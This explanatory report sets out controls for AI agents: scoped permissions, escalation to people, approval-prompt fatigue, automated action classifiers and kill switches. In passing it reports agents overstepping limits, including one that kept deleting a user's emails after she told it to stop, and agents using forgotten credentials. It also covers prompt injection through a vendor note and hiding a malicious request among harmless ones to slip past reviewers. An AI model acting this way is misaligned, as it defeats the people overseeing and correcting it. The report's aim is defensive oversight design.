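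A company would have to repeat these tests, because behaviour can change after people get used to a system. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites research on judges in Kentucky who adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then gradually returned to their earlier behaviour. The effects of training may also fade. In the hiring experiment by Wilson and colleagues, taking a test of unconscious racial associations beforehand increased participants' selection of candidates who did not fit common stereotypes by 13%, but the experiment was a single session.

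*Stuck on Suggestions* finds that research is mixed on whether time pressure increases automation bias, and that the effect may depend on the task. A company still has to give reviewers enough time to look at the evidence. If checking three sets of records takes 12 minutes, a reviewer with a target of 60 appeals in an eight-hour day has eight minutes for each and will have to skip some of the records.

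Reviewers under pressure may also use AI to do the review. *AI's human in the loop means you* (McClune, 2026) cites a report that several contractors who graded answers for OpenAI lost their jobs for using AI to do the grading. A company that pays for human review could unknowingly get a second model's opinion instead.

A published overturn rate would show whether a company's reviewers almost never change anything, but not whether the changes they make are right. Suppose two teams each review 1,000 outcomes, of which 100 are wrong. If one team corrects 80 mistakes and reverses 20 correct outcomes, while the other corrects 20 and reverses 80, both would report an overturn rate of 10%. Publishing the results of planted tests alongside the rate would reveal the difference.

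Participants in the Joint Research Centre's study complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. The experiment did not test whether such data would help them.

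## Limiting what an agent is permitted to do

Human review corrects an agent's mistakes only after they happen, and it misses many of them. A company can prevent some mistakes by limiting what the agent has the power to do. A scoped permission is a grant of authority limited by action, resource, amount, time or purpose. It should also state whether the agent may pass the authority on. For the client who asked the travel start-up's agent to cut the cost of a trip, a narrow permission might look like this:

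| Dimension | Limit | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Search fares and change a booking | The agent cancels the whole trip |
| Resource | Booking K7Q2 | It changes another passenger's booking |
| Amount | Up to $50 in fees | It pays a $300 fee to save $40 |
| Duration | Two hours | Someone who steals the credentials can still use them next month |
| Purpose | Making this trip cheaper | It uses the client's passport details to open a loyalty account |
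| Further delegation | None | Another company's agent gets the same powers |

A request should go through only if it satisfies every limit. Software can check the action, resource, amount and time by comparing the request with the permission. Purpose is harder to check, because a request to change booking K7Q2 looks the same whether the agent is saving the client money or has misunderstood the task.

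*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) separates task scoping, which limits what an agent may do, from resource scoping, which limits what it may use or change. The paper recommends starting with resources, because ordinary software can list them and enforce the limits exactly. Many forbidden tasks then become impossible because the agent cannot reach the resources they require.

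### Least privilege

A person or program should have only the authority its task requires, a principle security engineers call least privilege. Suppose the start-up's agent uses one master credential that works on 8,000 bookings. If the agent gets a booking number wrong, it could cancel any of them. If its permission covers only booking K7Q2, the airline's system will refuse the wrong number.

This principle is difficult to apply to agents because nobody knows in advance exactly what they will need. The client's agent might find that the cheapest trip uses a different airline and a train. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) raise this as an open question in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper from the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), part of the US standards agency NIST. One answer is to let the agent search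 widely but change very little, and have it request more authority when needed.

### Limits and instructions

A company can also write a limit into the model's prompt, such as "never spend more than $300", but the model may misread this instruction or follow contrary ones that someone has hidden in a web page, an attack called prompt injection. South and colleagues give the example of a user who puts credit card details in the prompt and tells the agent to keep to a budget. It would be safer for the booking service to store the card and refuse any payment above the limit, because that check works even if the model makes a mistake or someone tricks it.

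Most people would still rather describe a task in plain language than write a formal access rule. South and colleagues suggest combining the two. A user might write that an agent can edit the files for one project but not the project's financial folders. A model translates this into a formal rule, the user checks the rule, and ordinary software enforces it. However, the user may overlook a translation error, and an attacker could trick the model into writing a broader rule. The rule can also go out of date. A rule that blocks a folder called "financials2023" by name may not block next year's folder.

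Where the software runs also matters, because a check in the harness can fail if the agent finds another way to reach the same system. NIST's August 2026 post *Back to the Future* warns that agents may find forgotten credentials and use them to gain more access. A check by the airline applies to every request the airline receives, but it can enforce the client's $50 limit only if someone has told the airline about that limit.

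### One delegation, step by step

OAuth 2.0 is a widely used standard that lets one service use a person's account at another without learning the password. For example, a calendar app can use it to read someone's itinerary from an airline. If the airline supports OAuth, the client could give the agent access in the same way:

1. The harness sends the client to the airline's sign-in page. The client signs in there, so the agent never sees the password.
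2. The airline shows what the agent is asking for, which is permission to view and change booking K7Q2, and the client approves.
3. The airline issues an access token, a piece of data that represents this permission. It expires in 15 minutes.
4. When the model proposes a change, the harness sends the request to the airline with the token.
5. The airline checks that the token is genuine, has not expired, is meant for this service and covers the request. If the agent tries to cancel booking M4T9 instead, the airline refuses.
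6. The token expires. The client can also revoke the permission earlier.

Revoking an agent's token may not be enough to stop it in an emergency. Some services check only the token's signature and expiry time, so they keep accepting a revoked token until it expires. If an agent makes 20 changes a minute and its token has 15 minutes left, it could make 300 more changes.

The permission behind a short-lived token can also last longer than the token. OAuth can let software obtain new tokens while the user is away. This is convenient for a long task but could leave an agent with access for months, so the permission needs its own end date.

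Anyone who steals an ordinary token can use it, and NIST notes that people often leave tokens and permanent access keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. One defence is to bind the token to a secret key, so that a thief who copies only the token cannot use it. *AI Identity* (2026) describes another, which is to keep the real credentials in a secure vault and give the software only a reference to them. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting tokens. They cover issuing, verifying and revoking tokens, according to *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026).

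### What agents add to OAuth

*AI Identity* identifies two assumptions in OAuth that agents break. The first is that a person is present to give consent, but an agent may act long after its user has gone. The second is that one program contacts one service, but an agent may call several in a row. Companies that use OAuth unchanged tend to let the agent replay the user's token, so that it appears to be the user, or give it a permanent key with broad access. Both practices make it hard to establish who did what.

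South and colleagues would use three tokens:

- A user ID token identifies the person, as in an ordinary online login.
- An agent ID token identifies the agent and can describe its limitations.
- A delegation token, which the user signs, links the other two and states what the agent may do and until when.

The airline could then confirm that it is dealing with an agent and check whom the agent represents and what that person has allowed it to do. A description of the agent's limitations can also prevent mistakes. In one of South and colleagues' examples, a medical agent that reads only text ignores a specialist's video assessment. With a description of this limitation, the medical portal could flag the video for a person to review.

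Under this design, users might have to sign in separately for every service, and the company that verifies their identity could track which services their agents use. South and colleagues do not report a trial of their framework.

In its concept paper, the NCCoE asks how companies could apply existing standards, including OAuth, to agents. Its questions include how an agent proves its authority, how to link its actions to a person's approval, and how to keep logs that nobody can secretly alter. The first project would cover only agents inside a company's own systems, not those from untrusted outside sources. An airline dealing with a start-up's agent would therefore get little direct help from the project.

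The paper received over 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, who describes plans for a project to demonstrate the technology. NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project's web page, offers a summary of the responses and invites further comments, but the centre has yet to publish a project description. (The "SI" stands for super intelligence, which the page now uses in place of "AI".)

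IETF's *Agent Authorization Profile (AAP) for OAuth 2.0* (2026) would add information about the task, its limits and human oversight to OAuth tokens. IETF's *Agent Authorization Envelope (AAE)* (2026) would put an agent's task, limits and period of authority into one signed document. Both are drafts, not standards, and the February version of AAP expired in August.

### Payment mandates

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) shows how permissions can work when an agent spends money. Google has contributed it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops sign-in standards, and the alliance announced the work on April 28, 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Google and Mastercard Contribute Agentic Commerce Standards to FIDO Alliance*.

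The current version uses signed documents called mandates. A checkout mandate limits what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate limits how it may pay. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a purchase made while the user is away works like this:

1. The agent drafts both mandates.
2. A "trusted surface", a screen that must not depend on a language model, shows them to the user. Once the user approves, the system signs them and ties them to this agent's cryptographic key.
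3. The agent chooses something to buy, and the merchant sends a signed checkout with the items and price.
4. The agent completes the mandates for this purchase and signs them with its key. Each contains a hash of the checkout, a code that would no longer match if anyone altered the checkout.
5. The merchant checks the purchase against the checkout mandate, and the company that supplies the payment details checks the payment mandate. Both must use ordinary code with predictable results.
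6. The merchant and its payment processor return signed receipts.

A sample in AP2's *Payment Mandate* lets an agent pay one merchant up to $200 within an hour, and the agent uses it to pay $199. A payment of $201, or one to another merchant, would fail the check. AP2's *Agent Authorization* also requires the check to fail if the software does not recognise one of the limits, so a merchant with outdated software cannot ignore a limit.

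The mandates express purpose through a list of acceptable items. One sample mandate allows a single pair of women's gold sneakers. If the buyer needs them for a Saturday race and they arrive on Monday, the agent has still obeyed the mandate, unless the mandate included a delivery date. AP2 lets developers define new kinds of limit, but someone has to anticipate that the limit will matter.

In a dispute, the mandates and receipts together show what the user approved and what the merchant sold. This evidence is weaker when the agent's provider obtains the user's consent and signs the mandate itself, which is one of AP2's two arrangements for approval. If the user says she never approved the purchase, the signature proves only that the provider recorded an approval. AP2 does not specify how long companies must keep the records or how they should resolve disputes.

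### Permitted steps that add up to a forbidden result

A limit on each action does not limit the total. Suppose a user lets an agent spend up to $200 per purchase. The agent could make ten purchases and spend $2,000 without breaking the rule. If x₁, x₂, …, xₙ are the amounts, m is the limit per purchase and B is the overall budget, the software has to check both

xᵢ ≤ m for every purchase, and x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ ≤ B

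The second check requires a running total. AP2's budget limit works this way, but it needs one reliable count. If two payment companies each track only the purchases they handle, the agent could spend the budget twice.

Separate budgets cause a similar problem. If an agent may pay each of five suppliers $500 a week, it can spend $2,500 a week. Adding a sixth supplier raises the total to $3,000, even though nobody has approved a higher total. According to its documentation, the payments service Dakota therefore requires an overall ceiling on the amount or number of payments before a user can add a payee.

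Information is harder to limit because it can't simply be added up. Suppose a company's agent is allowed to see average salaries but not individual ones. Ten people in a team earn an average of $60,000. After one person joins and nobody else's pay changes, the average is $61,000. The agent can work out that the new employee earns 11 × $61,000 − 10 × $60,000 = $71,000, which it wasn't allowed to see.

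Booth and colleagues ask how a company should judge the sensitivity of data that an agent has combined, and whether the user may see the result. A company can avoid giving one agent access to certain sources together, or check what the agent sends out as well as what it reads. Neither precaution will catch every sensitive combination, and strict rules would also block a lot of legitimate work.

### Authority passed to a sub-agent

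An agent may give part of its task to another agent, called a sub-agent. If the travel agent hands over its own token so that a hotel company's agent can book a room, the hotel's agent could also change the client's flight. The travel agent should instead pass on a smaller permission. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025) proposes that nobody in the chain should be able to grant more authority than they hold, and that systems should check the whole chain. If P₁ is the client's permission to the travel agent, P₂ is the travel agent's permission to the hotel's agent, and P₃ is a further permission to a third agent, then

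P₁ ⊇ P₂ ⊇ P₃

which means that each permission contains everything in the next one.

Keeping each sub-agent's spending limit within the agent's own limit is necessary, but it does not control the total. Suppose the client allows $900 for a trip, and the travel agent lets two sub-agents spend $600 each. Each permission is within the limit, but together the sub-agents could spend $1,200. They need to draw on a shared balance, or the travel agent has to divide the $900 between them in advance.

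The sub-agent may also misunderstand its limits, especially if it belongs to another company with different systems. South and colleagues propose that it formally restate them before it starts. In their example, an accounting agent confirms that it has read-only access to two columns of a payments dataset, and the user or the first agent approves the restatement. Approval by the first agent is a weak check, because that agent might have made the mistake. It would be better for the software that holds the data to compare the restatement with the original permission.

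The industry has not settled on a way to preserve limits when one agent delegates to another. AP2's current specification leaves such delegation out of scope. NIST points to Transaction Tokens, a specification still in development for carrying limits along a chain of calls.

### Harm within the user's rights

Permissions would help in the passenger's original case, because the client had no right to cancel her booking. If U is the set of actions that the client may take and G is the set that the client has granted, the agent's authority should be

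U ∩ G

or the actions in both sets. Unlike the start-up's credentials, a token from the client's own airline account would not have worked on her booking.

Suppose instead that the client booked seats for a group that included the passenger, and that the airline lets whoever made a booking cancel any seat in it. The client gives the agent permission to change the group booking, and the agent cancels the passenger's seat to save money. The token is valid and the agent has stayed within its limits, but the passenger still finds out at the airport that she cannot fly.

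The start-up could bar the agent from cancelling a seat in another person's name without a further check, and software can enforce this rule by comparing the names. Other harms are much harder to describe in advance. The person whose agent attacked Scott Shambaugh was entitled to publish a blog, and a permission to publish posts would allow false accusations as well as fair criticism. Shi and DiFranzo make a similar point about customer service agents, which can follow a company's policy and still leave the people they affect without recourse.

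### What permissions contribute to an appeal

A recorded permission makes it easier to show that an agent exceeded its authority, because a reviewer can compare the permission with the action instead of guessing what the user meant. If the recorded permission covered only changes to K7Q2 and the agent cancelled M4T9, the passenger has proved her main point. The man who said he had never authorised a restaurant reservation could likewise have demanded the mandate for it.

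Limiting what an agent may do works only if the permission is specific. If a client agrees that an agent may "manage my travel", almost any change to a trip is arguably within its authority. A company that writes vague permissions gives its agent more freedom and makes complaints harder to prove. The affected person also needs to see the relevant part of the permission, though not the client's card details or travel plans.

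A client may be bound by an agent's action even if it exceeded the client's limits. South and colleagues describe the doctrine of apparent authority, under which someone can be responsible for what a representative did if an outsider reasonably believed the representative had permission. Suppose the client privately tells an agent to spend no more than $300, and it buys a $500 ticket. The airline could argue it had no reason to doubt the agent's authority. That argument would be much weaker if the token had included the limit. South and colleagues caution that it is unclear how courts will apply this doctrine to AI agents.

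An agent can act within a precisely defined permission and still treat people unfairly. Suppose an employer lets an agent reject any applicant who scores below 60, and it rejects 380 people on that basis. The records would show that every rejection was authorised, but not whether the score measures ability to do the job or puts older applicants at a disadvantage.

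## When an agent must stop and ask a person

Permissions cannot settle every case in advance. An agent with authority to change a group booking may be about to cancel a stranger's seat by mistake. Escalation means handing a case from the agent to a person or a higher authority under stated conditions, so that someone can prevent such mistakes. It works only if the right person gets the request, understands it and is still paying attention.

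### Three forms of escalation

| Form | Example | What the person supplies | Who acts next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for information | Which of two Friday flights does the client prefer? | A fact or a preference | The agent |
| Asking for approval | May the agent pay $40 to change booking K7Q2? | Consent to one stated action | The agent, if the person agrees |
| Handing the case over | An employee takes over a disputed refund | A decision and the work that follows | The person |

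Giving an agent information is different from approving an action, though the two are easy to confuse. A client who says the later flight is better has not consented to a $300 change fee. A harness that stored the answer as consent would record an approval nobody gave. Anthropic's developer documentation distinguishes between clarifying questions, which offer the user multiple-choice options, and approvals, which let one specific action go ahead.

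An agent's question can also influence the person's answer. In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts did a statistical analysis with a coding agent that researchers had randomly assigned to favour certain options. The analysts chose the favoured option 86% of the time. An agent that asks a client to choose between flights may, in effect, have already decided which one the client will take.

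When an agent hands a case to an employee, it must also lose its power to act on that case. Otherwise, the employee and the agent might both pay the same refund.

### What an escalation protocol must fix

| Element | What the company decides | Example: cancelling a seat in another person's name |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Which conditions stop the agent | The name on the seat is not the client's |
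| Recipient | Who has authority to answer | The passenger, or an airline employee who can contact her |
| Information | What that person sees | Whose seat it is, the saving, and the risk that the airline resells it |
| Time allowed | How long the agent waits | Four hours |
| Default | What happens if nobody answers | The seat stays booked |

The harness should make the agent stop and ask, because a model can lose track of an instruction to wait. In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected an OpenClaw agent to her email and told it to suggest deletions but not to act until she approved. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), this had worked for weeks on a smaller test inbox. On her real inbox, the agent started deleting messages and continued after she told it to stop. The instruction was apparently lost when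 the software condensed the larger inbox to fit the model's working memory. A harness that blocked every deletion until Yue approved it would have prevented this even after the instruction was lost.

Silence should not count as approval, so the usual default is to do nothing until the person answers. But waiting can also do harm. If a storm has cancelled the client's flight and the last seats on the next one are selling, the agent could place a free hold on a seat while it waits for an answer.

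A dangerous request can look harmless, so it matters what the approver sees. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who lets an agent send an auditor summary totals only. Instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice data into a report, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The auditor is an allowed recipient, so the approver can spot the problem only by knowing where the report's contents came from.

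The researchers had 80 volunteers judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer used one of four screens:

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
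| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Stating the consequence may have helped too, but after adjustment, the effect could be anything from a 20-point drop in unsafe approvals to a 4-point rise. Even with the best screen, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests and took twice as long as with the short description.

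### A rule for when to ask

An agent should ask when the expected harm from going ahead is greater than the cost of asking:

p × H > C

where p is the probability that the action is wrong, H is the harm it would then do, and C is the cost of asking, including the person's time and the delay.

Suppose a shop's agent is about to pay a $30 refund, and there is a 4% chance that the customer is not entitled to it. The expected harm is $1.20, so if asking an employee costs $2, the agent should pay the refund without asking. Asking would make sense only if the chance of a mistake were above 6.7%.

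Suppose an agent is about to permanently delete 4,000 old emails, and there is a 1% chance that this would destroy something the user needs, at a cost of $5,000. The expected harm is $50, so the agent should ask first. It should ask even if the chance is only 0.1%, which makes the expected harm $5.

If the deleted emails instead go to a folder where the user can recover them for 30 days, a mistake might cost $20 worth of the user's time. The expected harm falls to $0.20, so the agent can go ahead. Making an action reversible can therefore be better than asking a person about it.

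H has to include harm to everyone the action affects. Cancelling a passenger's seat might save the client $40 and cost the passenger $800. A company that counted only its own losses and its client's would leave out the $800, so its agent would ask a person too rarely.

The probability of error is also hard to estimate, and people disagree about what counts as risky. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) had a language model play three kinds of reviewer and label 125 actions by coding agents, and the three agreed only moderately. A company therefore needs to choose its thresholds openly and check them against actual mistakes.

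### When each prompt uses up attention

The simple rule assumes that the person always catches the mistake. If q is the probability that they do, asking is worthwhile only when q × p × H > C. If q is very low, the company should block the action or narrow the agent's permissions instead of asking.

Extra prompts can also make the approver less attentive to other requests. The rule then becomes

q × p × H > C + d × R

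where d is the amount by which one more prompt lowers q, and R is the total expected harm in the other requests that the same person reviews.

Suppose an employee reviews ten deletions a day, each with an expected harm of $50. She catches 90% of the mistakes, which prevents $450 of harm. The company then also asks her to approve 90 refunds a day like the one above. With 100 prompts a day, she catches only 50% of mistakes and prevents $304 of harm across both kinds of request, which is less than when she reviewed only deletions.

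Each refund prompt reduced the reviewer's catch rate by about 0.44 percentage points, which added $2.22 of expected harm from bad deletions and prevented at most $1.08 of expected harm from a bad refund. The refund prompts would therefore not be worth sending even if she could answer them instantly. The deletion prompts are still worth sending, because each one prevents $45 of expected harm.

Turan simulated the same effect with a reviewer who was perfectly reliable for 25 requests and then became steadily less so. The reviewer's fatigue let 57% of dangerous actions through when the system sent every action for review, compared with 42% in total when it sent only 64% of actions. Both rates are high partly because Turan chose difficult cases. Turan also assumed that reviewers tire, so the simulation shows the effects of fatigue but not how quickly real people lose attention.

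An attacker could exploit this by burying one malicious request among many harmless ones. In the simulation, when the system escalated most routine actions, 50 harmless actions were enough to get the malicious one approved 40% of the time. When it escalated about a quarter of routine actions, the attack failed until there were roughly 100 harmless actions.

### How people use approval prompts

The coding agent Claude Code provides some of the most detailed evidence from real use. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.)

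Anthropic thinks people move from approving each step to monitoring the work and stepping in when necessary. This is plausible, but experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, and people who stay for 750 sessions may have been more willing to delegate from the start.

Claude Code also stops by itself. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 completed turns by why it had stopped. The most common reasons were:

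- to offer a choice between approaches (35%);
- to gather diagnostic information or test results (21%);
- to clarify a vague or incomplete request (13%);
- to request missing credentials or access (12%);
- to get approval (11%).

Most of these stops were therefore requests for information. The figures do not show whether the agent stopped at the right moments.

People accept nearly all of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports an acceptance rate of 93%, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports 97%. Most commands are safe, so a high approval rate does not prove that people are careless.

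The August article describes an experiment that provides better evidence. A research vendor swapped a clearly dangerous command into one permission prompt in each of 1,053 paid testers' coding sessions. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The decline fits approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. But fatigue cannot explain why 83% of testers missed the command early on. They had no projects of their own at risk, and some may not have understood the command. Anthropic also sells the automated alternative it compared with the testers.

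People did better in an experiment with everyday tasks and plain-language prompts. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading private messages. People who had to approve every action blocked about 60% of these.

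Another group first set rules for spending, sending messages, deleting things and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each, and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They saw an average of 10.9 prompts, down from 18 in the first group, but blocked only about 40% of the unrequested actions. When the agent asked them about an unrequested action, they approved it 67% of the time, compared with 40% in the first group.

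Fewer prompts therefore do not necessarily make people more careful. People who had written rules may have felt they had already dealt with the danger. The comparison is imperfect because Yan added people to the second group later, without random assignment, and 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone.

Asking also slows the work down. Fortin (2026) reports in *At Anthropic, AI agents wait on people 80% of the time* that interactive Claude sessions at the company spent about 80% of their time waiting for someone to answer. Delays like this give people a reason to turn prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt did not make clear what the command would do to their files.

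Companies should also be careful about letting an agent learn from past approvals when to ask. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. A system that treated those clicks as a preference would stop asking because people had approved prompts without reading them.

### Four ways to ask less often

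A company can require approval only for irreversible actions. This would remove nearly all prompts, since Anthropic estimated in February that 0.8% of actions taken through its public API were irreversible. It would also focus reviewers' attention where a mistake does the most harm.

Software must recognise irreversible actions before it can ask a person to approve them. In a simulation by Yan, a model that sorted tools by their descriptions failed to stop 14% of the tools that a user's "never" rule should have blocked. Some harmful actions also look reversible. An agent that reads someone's private messages changes no data, but the loss of privacy can't be undone. A company should therefore also require approval for large payments, access to sensitive data and changes to other people's property.

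Automated classifiers can approve routine steps. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier checks actions that simpler rules have not already allowed. It receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's reasoning, so the agent cannot persuade it to approve an action. If the classifier refuses an action, the agent looks for a safer alternative. After three refusals in a row or 20 in total, the software asks a person, or ends the run if nobody is available.

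Anthropic reports that auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with 1,053 testers. OpenAI has a similar system for its coding agent, Codex, which normally works inside a sandbox, a restricted area where it can act without approval. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. The sandbox covered 9,280 of them, and the reviewing model checked the other 720. It refused seven, and the agent found a safer alternative for four of those. The agent had to stop and ask a person about only three of the 10,000 actions, whereas under manual approval it would have had to ask about 720.

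These classifiers still miss dangerous actions. In Anthropic's tests, auto mode blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions but allowed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone too far. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

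Approving a whole plan lets a person see how the steps fit together. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests, which suggests that they read plans more carefully. However, they may reject a plan because they want a different approach, not because they have found a danger.

A plan can also go out of date when the agent learns something new. If a client approves a plan to rebook two flights for $80 and the price rises to $300, or the plan starts to affect another person, the agent needs a new approval. Blanket approvals carry a similar risk. OpenAI lets Codex users approve a type of action for a whole session. This saves time, but the approval may cover a later action they would have refused.

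With sampling, a person checks a random selection of actions. This takes little effort, and over time it shows how often the agent makes mistakes. Markus Nispel, an executive at the networking company Extreme Networks, argues in TechRadar's *Why "I approve" can become the most dangerous button in enterprise AI* that people should evaluate outcomes instead of approving every action. He also warns that a log may not flag every change an agent made, so reviewers should check the affected systems too.

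Sampling is a poor way to prevent individual mistakes. Suppose an agent takes 2,000 actions a day, ten of which are seriously wrong, and an employee checks 5% of all the actions in advance. She has only a 40% chance of seeing even one of the ten.

A sensible combination of controls would start with narrow permissions. OpenAI likewise advises developers to adjust the sandbox if too many ordinary actions need review. A classifier could then check routine steps, and people could approve plans for long tasks. Any action that is irreversible or harmful to outsiders would need its own approval. Sampling would show whether the other controls were working.

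Anthropic argues that governments should not require a person to approve every action, because this would slow people down without necessarily improving safety. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this view, but the experiments support it. A better rule would require companies to test whether their approvers catch dangerous requests.

### When someone else needs a human

Most of these controls ask the person using the agent for approval, but that person may not have the authority to give it. Shi and DiFranzo recommend a checkpoint when an action affects people other than the one who delegated it. Anthropic describes an agent that was asked to "cancel my job" and tried to delete the computing job with the closest name, which might have belonged to someone else. Auto mode is designed to block this, but if it asked the user for approval instead, the user could confirm which job they meant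 but could not authorize deleting another person's job.

A customer dealing with a company's agent can at least ask for a human, and the request is evidence that something has gone wrong. Suppose a shop's agent handles 5% of complaints wrongly, and that 40% of the customers it treats wrongly ask for a human, compared with 5% of other customers. About 30% of those who ask have then been treated wrongly. If a mistake costs a customer $80, the expected harm per request is about $24, which easily justifies $6 of an employee's time. Among customers who do not ask, the expected harm is only about $2.60 each.

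A shop may refuse to transfer a customer from its agent to an employee, because the shop pays for the employee while the customer bears most of the harm from a refusal. European and American laws on automated decisions offer limited help, because a customer to whom the agent keeps offering the same three options may not have received a decision to challenge.

EU rules on financial services sold at a distance come closer to a right to speak to a human. Since June 2026, they have required member states to ensure that consumers using online tools such as chatbots can obtain human intervention before signing a contract and, in justified cases, afterwards. The rules do not cover airline bookings or shop refunds.

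A company can promise access to a human in its policy, but it may be free to change that policy later. Developers' safeguards do not guarantee this access either. For example, Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists actions that Claude Code does not approve automatically, including certain dangerous deletions. These protections give the person running the agent a say, but not a customer on the other side of the transaction.

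A company that wants to offer a real handover to an employee should let customers request one with a button or in ordinary words, and the agent should not be able to refuse. The harness should hold any disputed action that has not yet happened and send the employee the action record, so that the customer does not have to start again. The employee needs authority to change the outcome. If nobody is on duty, the company should say when someone will call and pause any deadline the customer has to meet until then.

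## Pausing, stopping and undoing an agent's work

Permissions and approval prompts will let some harmful actions through, so someone must be able to stop an agent while it is working. People call almost any such control a kill switch, whether it pauses one task, cuts off an agent's access or withdraws a model from all its users. These controls have very different effects, and none of them reverses what the agent has already done.

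### Ways to stop an agent and repair its work

Suppose the travel start-up's agent is rebooking trips for its clients and begins cancelling strangers' seats.

| Control | Who can trigger it | What survives | What has already happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause: the harness holds the agent's next action | The client, the start-up, or the harness on its own | The task, the agent's memory and its credentials | Earlier cancellations stand |
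| Cancelling the task | The client or the start-up | The agent and its other tasks | The client's trip may be half changed |
| Revoking credentials: the airline refuses the agent's requests | The airline, or the person who granted access | The running program and any other credentials it holds | Requests the airline has accepted stand |
| Fleet shutdown: every agent the start-up runs stops | The start-up, or the company hosting its software | The model, and other companies' agents | Many clients' trips may be half changed |
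| Withdrawing the model | Its developer, perhaps under a government order | The harness, the credentials and any downloaded copies of the model | Earlier cancellations stand, and unrelated customers lose the service |
| Rollback | Whoever controls the changed system | Effects outside that system, such as emails | Other people may have relied on the change |
| Compensating action | The start-up or the airline, perhaps under a court order | The original effect | The passenger has lost her seat and gets another seat or money |

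A kill switch has to stop the agent and remove its power to act. If the start-up only stops the program, other software may restart it, or a sub-agent may carry on with its own token. If the airline only revokes one credential, the agent keeps running and may hold others.

A pause is milder, because the start-up can inspect the work and then let the agent continue. But prices and bookings keep changing during a pause. Before the agent resumes, the harness should read the airline's records again and ask the client to renew any approval that is out of date.

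Rollback can itself do harm. If an agent overwrites a shared file on Monday and a colleague edits the file on Tuesday, restoring Sunday's version deletes the colleague's work.

Database engineers have long handled jobs with several steps by pairing each step with another that compensates for it, a method Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described in *Sagas* (1987). If an agent has booked a flight, a hotel and a car before someone stops it, the software cancels the car, then the hotel, then the flight. Any of these cancellations can fail or incur a fee, so a person should check the ones that are expensive or affect somebody else.

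### Where it is safe to stop

Factory engineers faced a similar problem with machines. IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop:

| Category | What happens to the machine | Closest equivalent for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | It loses power at once | The start-up ends the program and revokes its credentials immediately |
| 1 | It comes to a controlled stop, then loses power | The harness completes or reverses the current step, then revokes the credentials |
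| 2 | It comes to a controlled stop and keeps power | The harness pauses the agent |

Cutting the power is not always the safest choice. A robot arm that loses power while lifting a heavy part may drop it. Engineers therefore plan for a safe state, a condition the machine can stay in without hurting anyone.

A safe state is a point at which stopping the agent leaves nobody worse off than if it had finished the task or never started it. For example, an agent might change a client's flight by placing a free hold on a new seat, cancelling the old ticket, and then paying for the new one. Stopping after the hold is harmless, but stopping after the cancellation could leave the client without a flight. The start-up can reduce this danger by having the agent pay for the new seat before it cancels the old ticket. A badly timed stop would then leave the client with two tickets, which is expensive,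 but she could still travel.

Under the standard, an emergency stop must be category 0 or 1. By the same reasoning, a pause should not be a company's only emergency control, because a paused agent keeps its credentials and could act again if the pause failed. A controlled stop should have a time limit, and ordinary code rather than the agent should carry out the closing steps. Otherwise, the agent could keep working on the task on the grounds that it was finishing up.

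Stopping a machine usually ends the harm it is doing, but a stopped agent may already have scheduled a payment for tomorrow or published a false accusation that people are still sharing.

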